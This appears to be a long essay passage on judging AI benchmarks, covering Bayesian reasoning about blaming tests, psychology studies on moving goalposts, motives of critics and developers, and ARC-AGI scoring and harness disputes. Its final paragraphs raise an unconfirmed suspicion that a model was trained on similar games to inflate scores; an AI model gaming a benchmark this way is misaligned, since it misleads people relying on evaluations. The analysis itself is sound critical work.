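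Under the formula, the main belief can also fall sharply. If the sceptic had been 99% sure that a machine without the ability couldn't pass, P(h) would have dropped from 98% to about 33%. So someone who spent years calling a test an excellent measure of reasoning should change their mind a lot when a machine passes it, and more than someone who always doubted the test.

Gershman uses "ad hoc" for auxiliary hypotheses that seemed improbable beforehand but would make an awkward result very likely if they were true. He sees no sharp line between these and respectable auxiliary hypotheses. "The questions were all on the web" and "a member of staff typed the answers" might both be ad hoc in this sense, but the first deserves much more belief because leaked questions are far more common than hidden typists.

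The sceptic's 2% also needs a defence. It would be reasonable if the machine had recently failed dozens of ordinary tasks that require the ability. If it comes only from a dislike of the idea of intelligent machines, the arithmetic is the same, but nobody else has a reason to start from that number. Someone who believes machines lack intelligence by definition starts at exactly zero, and no number of passes will change that, since zero multiplied by anything is zero.

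### Three passes

Suppose the machine passes three tests of the same ability, and a flaw in one test makes flaws in the others neither more nor less likely. Each pass multiplies the odds by about 4.2, so the three passes together multiply them by about 73. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.02 to about 1.5, a probability of 60%.

Now suppose one flaw would undermine all three tests, so they are either all valid or all flawed. An able machine passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. An unable machine passes three valid tests with probability 0.05³, or about 0.0001, and three flawed tests with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. The tests have a 30% chance of being flawed, so an unable machine's overall chance of passing all three is about 0.065. The three passes multiply the odds that the machine is able by only about 11, which raises the sceptic's probability to 19%.

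| Passes | Sceptic's belief if the flaws are independent | Sceptic's belief if one flaw affects every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 19% |

Even 19% may be too high. It assumes that a machine without the ability has an independent 60% chance of passing each flawed test, but a machine that has learned to exploit a flaw can probably exploit it again. If one success with the flaw guaranteed the rest, three passes would be about as much evidence as one, and the sceptic's estimate would stay near 8%.

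Independent passes also restore some of the sceptic's trust in the tests. That trust fell to 21% after one pass, but after three independent passes it rises to 48% for each test, because it is less likely that three separate flaws all let an unable machine through. If any flaw would be shared by all three tests, trust keeps falling, to 13%.

Philosophers have disagreed about how much independence helps. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an unreliable instrument as one that gives random answers. Repeated positive results from one instrument make it look less random, so two results from the same instrument can support a hypothesis more than two results from different ones. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. Claveau and Grenier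 extended that model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and proved that, other things being equal, two positive reports from fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more than two from sources that share all their faults. Claveau's assumption seems better for most benchmarks, because leaked answers and shortcuts push scores in one direction, though Bovens and Hartmann's might suit a hurried human judge.

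Claveau and Grenier also found cases where a second success lowers belief in a hypothesis. In one of their examples, a source that is probably reliable reports that a prediction of the hypothesis has come true, and belief in the hypothesis rises from 50% to 79%. The same source then confirms a different prediction, and belief falls to 67%. Both predictions were unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis was right, so after two confirmations it looks more likely that the source would confirm any prediction. This can't happen with the three tests above, because an able machine is always more likely to pass than an unable one. But it could happen if a company's own evaluators reported that its model had succeeded at several improbable feats.

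In practice, sources usually share some faults but not others. When the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, another group, ICARUS, could check the result. Claveau notes that the two groups used the same beam from the CERN laboratory but different detectors. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detecting equipment, so it helped that ICARUS had its own.

AI benchmarks are often more alike than their names suggest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviewed papers introducing models such as GPT-3, BERT and LaMDA and found that they repeatedly used Winograd-style tests and related collections as stand-ins for broad reasoning. Levesque's Winograd schemas and WinoGrande both assume that working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense, so passing both does not provide two independent reasons to believe that a machine has it.

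So it can be reasonable to blame one test, or even three if they could share a flaw, but the sceptic can't reasonably stay at 2% after many independent passes. A fourth would take them to 86%, and even somebody who started at one in a million would think the ability more likely than not after ten. To stay at 2%, the sceptic would have to say that unable machines pass these tests as often as able ones. In that case failures on the tests were never evidence either, and the sceptic should stop citing them.

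Promoters can misuse the same arithmetic by leaving results out. If the machine also failed a fourth independent test, the sceptic's belief should fall from 60% to 16%, but a sceptic who hears only about the three passes will stay at 60%.

### Where the numbers come from

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, that this kind of calculation doesn't solve Duhem's problem. She argues that scientists often find out which hypothesis to blame by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. She is right that dividing up the blame is no substitute for an investigation, but the calculation does show how much an investigation could matter. If an audit established that the test in the example was valid, the reader should be 82% confident in the ability. If the audit found the flaw, the figure would be 27%. The sceptic's figures would be 27%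 and 3% respectively.

A tester can also measure some of the inputs, for example by giving the benchmark to a system that certainly lacks the ability and seeing how often it passes. Gershman describes how James Chadwick used a similar check to settle a 1920s dispute between Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain materials gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants had seen flashes on a screen and Rutherford's had not. Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been emitted. In the 2025 Turing test, ELIZA was the system without the ability, but it was a weak check because a modern model that also lacked the ability might be much better at finding shortcuts.

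*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: a benchmark fails if any system without the ability can pass it. Even the valid test in the example would fail, since one in twenty machines without the ability passes. But a pass can still justify changing one's mind if machines with the ability pass much more often than those without it.

The other inputs are judgements, and people should write them down before they see the result so that they can't adjust them to suit it. The example also assumes that trust in the test is independent of belief in the machine. Bovens and Hartmann warn that a hypothesis and its auxiliaries are often "hopelessly interconnected". A person who thinks that intelligence is largely skill with language will probably trust written tests and also expect a lot from language models, so if that opinion is wrong, both numbers will be wrong.

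"Ability" must also mean the same thing throughout the calculation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the more abstract a conclusion from a score is, the more conditions it depends on and the more evidence those conditions need. Someone might be 95% sure that a test is a valid measure of working out pronouns but only 40% sure that it is a valid measure of common sense. If they use the 95% figure to conclude that the machine has common sense, the result is worthless. Multiplying the odds from a chess match, a coding test and a typed conversation is equally worthless unless all three test the same defined ability.

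## Looking for motives in critics and promoters

A sceptic's low starting estimate may come from experience with the machine or from a dislike of the idea of intelligent machines, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic. To find out whether wishes influence such judgments, psychologists have to vary what people want or fear while keeping the evidence the same. They have begun to do this, though mostly by asking members of the public about human nature and art.

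### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject at Stanford when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports their impression that people who discussed such milestones "often seemed defensive" and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin thought the explanation might lie in social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If people had started to see AI as a rival group, they might respond to its advances by changing their idea of what makes us human.

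Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants altogether. They first listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

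For the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Later studies examined other explanations, such as that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning AI advances produced the effect.

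Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but they did not. Santoro told Simmons that people still considered logic just as central to human nature, even if machines now do it better. The experiments therefore support only half of the popular story about moving goalposts, that people give more weight to what machines seem to lack. Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI effect", which is confusing because that name usually refers to people giving less weight to what machines can do, which the experiments did not find.

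The half they did find may not be defensive. "Essential to being human" can mean something a person can't do without, or something that sets people apart from everything else. Someone who has just read about computers is more likely to have the second meaning in mind than someone who has just read about trees, and could rate love higher for that reason alone. Participants also weren't rating signs of intelligence, so they could decide that love matters more than they had thought and still agree that a machine reasons well.

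In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened.

### A study that found the other half

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, report three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. They studied agency, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communicating. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, still had little agency and were at an early stage of development. A third group read nothing. All 240 participants then rated seven abilities from 1 ("more essential for robots")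 to 7 ("more essential for humans").

The average was 4.65 for people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 for those who had read about limited ones and 5.01 for those who had read nothing. The difference between the two groups of readers was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the "limited" text would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the "highly capable" text about two times in three.

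The second experiment, with 350 people, produced a difference of about 0.48 on the same scale. It also measured views on the capacity for experience, such as having emotions and desires, and found no significant change, so the pattern is the reverse of Santoro and Monin's.

| | Santoro and Monin | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How essential is this to being human? | Is this more essential for robots or for humans? |
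| Abilities machines seem to have | No fall | Fell |
| Abilities machines seem to lack | Rose | No significant change |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier research asked about abilities people had long regarded as shared with machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, so the ratings were low whatever participants read. But Santoro and Monin's list also included logic and communicating. The wording of the questions probably matters at least as much. Suppose a woman thinks planning is essential to human beings and then reads that chatbots plan well. If someone asks how essential planning is to being human, she has no reason to change her answer. If someone asks whether it is more essential for robots or for humans, she may move towards the middle of the scale because planning now seems essential to robots too. Her score falls, although she values planning in people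 as much as ever. (All three averages in the first experiment were above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants still considered agency more essential for humans.)

The evidence about motive has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in ratings to "distinctiveness threat", a feeling that the line between one's own group and another is disappearing. They measured it by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines", but someone might agree with that without feeling threatened. People who had read about capable robots agreed more, and this accounted statistically for a small part of the fall.

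In the third experiment, 330 people read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, and the other half read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency as less essential for humans, but the difference was small (d of about 0.24). That text, too, gave people information as well as a possible threat, so they may have believed what they read rather than reacted to a threat.

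### Judging art by its maker

Art allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can show everyone the same picture and change only what they say about who made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked a work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was greater among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

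The label tells people something relevant, even if their reaction to it looks like prejudice. Block's example of a chess player who copies grandmasters' moves shows that we sometimes have good reason to admire a performance less once we know how it was produced. Many people admire a painting partly as an achievement, and they may reasonably call it less creative if they think nobody struggled over it.

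This defence doesn't work for every judgment. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes Alwin de Rooij's analysis of nearly 200 effect sizes, which found that knowing an image came from AI affected how people interpreted it, and even how they perceived its colour and brightness. No theory of creativity implies that a picture is duller because a machine made it. Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* reports related work by Blaine Horton of Columbia University and his co-authors, whose participants valued AI-labelled works less even when they admitted they often couldn't tell the difference. The label had less influence on ratings of complexity and emotional intensity, though, and the drop in value was smaller when participants weren't asked to compare human and AI works directly.

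People can also value a picture less without changing their opinion of AI. Malecki (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, found that an AI label reduced appreciation but had no significant effect on how threatening people considered AI or whether they accepted it as an artist.

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to showing a change of criterion than a lower rating for one picture does, because it examines which standards people use for art made by humans. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, people in Reddit art forums and critics on the art website Artnet gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. This comparison is hard to interpret by itself, since ChatGPT appeared only months after several popular image generators, and the people writing in a forum change over time, which invites the crowd error. A preregistered experiment,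 whose plan the researchers filed before collecting data, supports the finding. Participants who judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave such criteria more weight in judging the human-made one than participants who saw only human work.

There is some evidence, then, that seeing what machines can do changes people's standards, but in this case people applied the new standards to human artists too. If a critic comes to care more about what a sculptor lived through, and now marks down human sculptors whose work shows little of it, the critic's taste has changed, perhaps for a defensive reason, but the critic is applying the same standard to machines and people.

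### Belief or wish

Millet and colleagues interpret the stronger bias among people who consider creativity uniquely human as an attempt to defend a shaken worldview. But a person who sincerely holds that belief would expect a machine's picture to be less creative, whatever they wished were true. Most experiments can't separate the effects of belief and desire, because both usually lead to the same judgement.

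*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reviews a long dispute over this problem. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with strong views on matters such as the death penalty several studies that differed in method and conclusion. Participants judged the quality of a study by its conclusion rather than its method. Some psychologists defend this apparent wishful thinking with the same reasoning that lowered the sceptic's trust in a test from 70% to 21% after a machine passed it. If you have good reason to think a result is false, you also have some reason to suspect the study that produced it. By 1982 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi thought the dispute might be impossible to settle.

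In 2011, Anthony Bastardi, Eric Uhlmann and Lee Ross looked for motives by studying people whose beliefs and wishes conflicted. They chose future parents who thought home care was better for children but intended to use day care. These people read about two studies with opposite conclusions. One had assigned children to home care or day care at random, and the other had compared statistically matched children. Participants preferred the method of whichever study had found that day care did no harm. If belief alone had guided them, they should have preferred the method of the study that favoured home care. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't measure such beliefs and wishes very accurately, but the result is still better evidence of a motive than any of the experiments on AI.

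Charles Ebersole repeated the experiment in 2019 with a large sample, and asked some participants which method they considered more valid before they learned what either study had found. People who have already chosen a method should have less room to pick the convenient one afterwards. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed his data and reproduced the predictions he had registered about precommitment.

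### Criteria made to fit the candidate

A hiring experiment clearly illustrates how people can build a criterion to fit the result they prefer. In their 2005 paper *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants decided that whichever quality the man had was the one a police chief needed, though they did not credit him with more of either quality. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the preference for men disappeared.

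Critics and promoters can move the goalposts without saying anything false about a machine. They may agree on exactly what it did and differ only about what intelligence requires. If the machine has an enormous memory but learns slowly, a critic can decide that intelligence is mainly quick learning, while a promoter can decide that it is mainly knowledge. Each may even believe that they have always thought so.

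*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) describes similar behaviour in six studies. People who judged others on questionable grounds, such as social group, justified their judgments with more acceptable criteria.

However, Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the 2005 research on hiring and treated the original explanation as one of four competing explanations. The other three were that participants followed their expectations about men and women, reasoned from liberal convictions, or guessed the study's purpose. Liberal convictions could easily lead people to favour the woman, so the preference for men may not appear in another sample or a later decade.

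The same article shows that well-known results can hold up poorly when retested. Uhlmann and others had argued, from fairly small samples, that Americans have a unique moral attitude to work. When researchers tested three of the supporting effects on more than 5,000 people in four countries, one disappeared. The other two replicated, but outside the United States as well, so they no longer supported the claim about Americans. The hiring experiment clearly shows how people can choose a criterion to fit a preference, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so, even in hiring.

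### An experiment on experts

The participants in these experiments rated human attributes, pictures, child-care research or job applicants, not AI benchmarks. Even the Artnet critics, who are experts in their own field, weren't judging whether a test measures reasoning. So we can't use these results to say how much of any AI researcher's reaction comes from pride.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe a new reasoning test to a few hundred specialists, tell half of them that a machine had passed and the other half that it had failed, and ask everyone how well the test measures reasoning. Lower ratings from the first group wouldn't prove bias, because someone who considers the machine unlikely to have the ability should trust the test less after a pass. To check for bias, the researchers would need to ask for each specialist's probabilities beforehand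 and see whether trust fell further than those probabilities justify.

Researchers could also borrow the method used with the future parents and look for specialists whose beliefs and wishes conflict. One specialist might expect machines to reason well soon and dread it. Another might have invested savings in a company whose product they doubt. If the first were harder to convince of AI progress than their expectations warranted, and the second were easier to convince, motive would be the likelier explanation.

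### What each side stands to gain

Critics may want humans to remain special, as Larry Tesler and Turing both suspected, but they can also have more ordinary interests. A professor who has taught for thirty years that a certain kind of machine could never understand language will find it awkward when one seems to. An illustrator may lose work if clients come to believe that software is creative. A well-known sceptic has readers who expect more scepticism.

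Developers have funding, sales and prestige to gain, and their employees may own shares. Developers also have more control over what the public sees. Tierney and colleagues complain that scientists often measure an outcome in several ways and publish only the version that best supports their conclusion. Similarly, a company that has run its model on thirty benchmarks can announce only the most favorable results. A company may also be free to choose the definition that a milestone depends on, such as the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system as widely capable as a person.

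Critics sometimes benefit from an easier criterion, and developers from a harder one. A campaigner who warns that AI is dangerous has a stronger case if the machines are highly capable. A company sued over something its chatbot wrote may prefer the court to think that the program only predicts words. University researchers can build a reputation by showing either that a model reasons or that it doesn't. We can therefore infer less about the direction of somebody's bias from their job than we might expect, and we have to examine how they argue.

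### Signs of motivated reasoning

One sign of bias is applying a standard to only one side. A critic may say a chatbot can't reason because irrelevant details mislead it, but never ask how often such details mislead people. A promoter may want independent confirmation of a competitor's score but publish their own company's score without it. This may be an oversight, so it is fair to point it out and see how they respond. If they apply the standard to both sides, or drop it, the charge of bias is much weaker.

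Critics who refuse to name any result that would convince them also invite suspicion, though some have good reasons. A critic may think that no single test can establish common sense, but should then be able to describe a combination of results that would. Searle's followers refuse because they hold on principle that no behaviour could prove that a program understands. Promoters should face the same question, but seldom do. Someone who is sure that a model reasons should be able to say which failures would make them doubt it.

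In some arguments the conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how a theory in trouble acquires a "protective belt" of exceptions and qualifications. Any one of these may be correct, as the proposal of an unseen planet, Neptune, was. They become suspicious when they appear only after unwelcome results and always rescue the same conclusion. Tierney and colleagues apply a sensible rule to psychologists who blame a failed replication on a hidden difference between the two experiments. Such explanations are generally unpersuasive if they come afterwards, but very informative if someone predicted the difference and then demonstrated it. The rule applies equally to a critic who suspects leaked answers and to a promoter who says the instructions confused the model.

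What people choose to check also shows what they want to be true. If a laboratory examines a benchmark's questions only when its model gets them wrong, it will find the faulty questions that lowered the score and miss the ones that raised it. A critic who looks for leaked answers only after a model passes will make the opposite mistake. Both may accurately report everything they find. Deciding what to check before seeing the results prevents this bias, as committing to hiring criteria did in 2005. Betting on a stated outcome adds a financial reason to be careful.

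Publicly admitting an error or a failed idea is some evidence against bias. Hofstadter and McDermott both said publicly that they had been wrong about chess. Santoro and Monin reported that half of their memorable idea about moving goalposts had failed. People who make such admissions can still be biased about something else, but at least one unwelcome result has changed what they say.

### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

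Even if we were certain that a critic rejected a test because the result hurt their pride, it wouldn't follow that the test is sound. Rejecting a claim because of its origin rather than the evidence is called the genetic fallacy. If an accountant who hates his employer reports that money is missing, his hatred may explain why he went through the books, but we still have to read them to find out whether the money is there.

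A motive may even help people find flaws in a benchmark. Someone who badly wants a machine to have cheated will look harder for shortcuts and may find some that a neutral reader would miss. If they find a pair of questions that give away their own answers, anyone else can confirm it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, since its own models are evaluated on it, but that interest doesn't affect whether the test rejects them.

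Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. If a company announces a high score on a test that no outsider has seen, the announcement is weaker evidence because the company gains from it. The same goes for a critic who says "I tried it and it couldn't do it" without giving the question. In both cases, the source's interests affect how likely they are to make the claim even if it is false. Once other people can repeat the test, they no longer need to rely on the source.

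A biased person can also mislead by leaving things out, even if all their statements are true and their arguments are sound. If someone reports a machine's three passes but not its failure on a fourth test, a listener who checks each pass will find nothing wrong. So when a speaker has a strong stake in the answer, it is worth asking how many tests they ran and whether they would have reported unfavorable results.

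## Replacing a passed test: the ARC-AGI series

After a machine passes a test, someone usually proposes a harder one. They may have learned from the result what the old test missed, or they may have decided long ago that machines aren't intelligent and need a new reason to say so. Machines fail the new test in either case, at least at first, so we can't tell from their failure which reason the proposer had.

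Imre Lakatos, who described the "protective belt" of exceptions around a theory in trouble, also proposed a way to tell useful changes from evasive ones. He called a research programme progressive if the changes its members make in response to contrary evidence lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain the evidence away. The predictions also have to be risky, meaning they would probably fail if the theory were wrong. The prediction of Neptune was risky because astronomers had calculated a precise position for the planet. The prediction of Vulcan was also risky, but it failed. Newtonian astronomy would have begun to degenerate if its defenders had kept inventing reasons why nobody could see Vulcan.

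*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by a university teacher, applies this distinction to AI. It compares some passed tests to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. In one example, a student had made close friends online, entirely through text. While thinking about friendship with chatbots, the student realised that these human friendships had always assumed that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other, which a chatbot can't do. This criterion already applied to people, but nobody had needed to state it before.

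According to the essay, critics who find such a criterion should build a new test and make new predictions with it, instead of inventing excuses for a fixed conclusion. Its main example of this is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. It argues that even a fourth version wouldn't move the goalposts, because each release specifies in advance what we would observe if the ability being tested were present.

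The comparison with Neptune is a little generous. A benchmark is more like the telescope, and its designers predict nothing by publishing it unless they also say what results they expect. They might predict that systems which passed the old test will fail the new one, but this isn't very risky, since they can test current systems before publishing. It is riskier to predict what kind of advance a pass will require, or what else a system that passes will be able to do.

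### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how skilled it is at any particular task. Imagine two people who know equally much about similar games and learn a new card game. If they end up playing equally well, but one needed ten hands and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. By the same definition, playing a game superbly shows little intelligence in a program that has practised it millions of times.

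Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 squares, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The example rules in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) include moving objects as if gravity pulled on them and removing everything except the largest structure.

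Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help with new ones, and each comes with too few examples to learn the rule by statistics alone. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

People later called this set ARC-AGI-1. The original name described its contents fairly well. Adding "AGI" encouraged readers to take a high score as a sign of general intelligence, which is construct inflation unless a high score does show that.

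### Three versions in seven years

AI systems did poorly on the first version for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop in 2024, recounts the history. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Large language models did worse, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. That year Chollet told an interviewer that whether such models would master the puzzles was an empirical question, but he doubted that making them bigger would be enough. In December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

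ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 in the same format. Its puzzles require the solver to reason in several steps, apply rules in sequence, or interpret symbols. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with about 30 for the first version. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), though commercial models soon overtook it.

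ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, has a few buttons and sometimes a pointer, and gets no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
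|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| 2 | Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
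| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

On the first two versions, a score is the share of puzzles solved, while on the third, a player earns credit for each completed level according to how many actions it took. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the machine needs a, the machine earns (h ÷ a)² for the level, up to a limit. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation chose this rule to penalise blind trial and error. The rule also fits Chollet's definition, since it measures how efficiently a system learns as well as whether it succeeds.

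### What "100% solvable by humans" means

When the foundation released the third version, it said that people could solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. One online critic, momom2, called this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had arranged their measurements to get the result they wanted.

The human half of the contrast is misleading, because "100%" means only that somebody could finish each game. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of about ten people finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people finished each of the 25 public games. These add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The calculation of the human standard also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so the typical person whose actions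 set it is typical only of those who completed the level.

Some readers took the 100% to be an ordinary player's score. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claimed that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had made a similar complaint about the second version, that the human standard was surprisingly low and that GPT-5.2 had already passed it.

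The machine half of the contrast is better supported. Testers stop a model on any level once it has used five times the typical human number of actions. A model that finished every level just within that limit would earn one twenty-fifth of the credit, or 4%. Scores below 1% therefore can't come from the squaring alone, and show that the models were failing to finish most of the levels.

### Changes to the scoring after release

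On 14 April 2026, three weeks after the release, the foundation changed the scoring, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. Machines had been compared with the second-best human on each level, but are now compared with the median of the people who completed it. If five people finished a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions and a machine took 40, the machine would have scored 9% under the old rule, measured against the person who took 12 actions, and would score 25% under the new one, measured against the person who took 20.

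The foundation explained that one lucky early choice in a game could have set the old standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because players who beat the standard on nearly every level could still lose marks for one poor result. It estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and machines.

These changes lowered the criterion but made little practical difference at the time. They explain why sources disagree about the launch scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. No machine was close to passing, so the foundation wasn't reacting to a pass, and the reasons it gave apply equally to human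 players. The changes also helped machines, which is evidence against the view that the foundation always adjusts its tests to make machines look worse.

### Two harnesses and a memory problem

A much larger dispute concerns what a model may retain between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

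Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra arrived five weeks later, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% for $18,817.

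The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. Volunteers at the foundation's testing centre in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from the previous move. If the staff had erased that memory after every move and left them only a notepad, they would probably have done much worse, and nobody would have concluded that they couldn't learn. OpenAI's complaint also meets the conditions for a good excuse. OpenAI named the obstacle before Astra's result appeared, scores rose when testers removed it, and remembering one's own reasoning doesn't reveal how a game works.

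The foundation has reasons to keep the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same interface, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from a company's software, and outsiders can read the notes. Learning what to write down is also a skill, so a model that does well with notes alone has shown more than one that needs its full reasoning. But the foundation didn't ask its human volunteers to show that skill, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, even though the Standard harness seems fairer for comparing companies' models.

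Neither choice justifies mixing the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still an enormous improvement in two months. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. It also found that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published page says 99.99%. ARC Prize's results include 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI may simply have switched to its best run.

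The foundation had written in its April paper that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness". It changed that practice by reporting a Provider Adapter score, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation calling the adapter "new" on the day it published the result. But the change was consistent with its stated reason for the ban, which was that general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific help. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. Keeping a model's own reasoning isn't task-specific help of that kind. The foundation had also predicted in the paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside companies' products.

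With either harness, the models still receive the grid as text, while people see coloured shapes. The foundation argues that this isn't what holds models back, since the Duke harness worked so well on one game with the same input. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends on perception rather than planning. If that is right, a low score might show only that a model has trouble perceiving the grid.

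Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", according to TNW. The foundation warned in its paper that a company could train a model on so many similar games that it hardly needed to work anything out during the test. We would expect such a model to score nearly perfectly without extended reasoning. But it should also have scored higher than 62.7% with only its notes, and Astra may have reasoned in its ordinary replies. The suspicion that Astra was trained this way is unconfirmed, but worth checking with games of a new kind.

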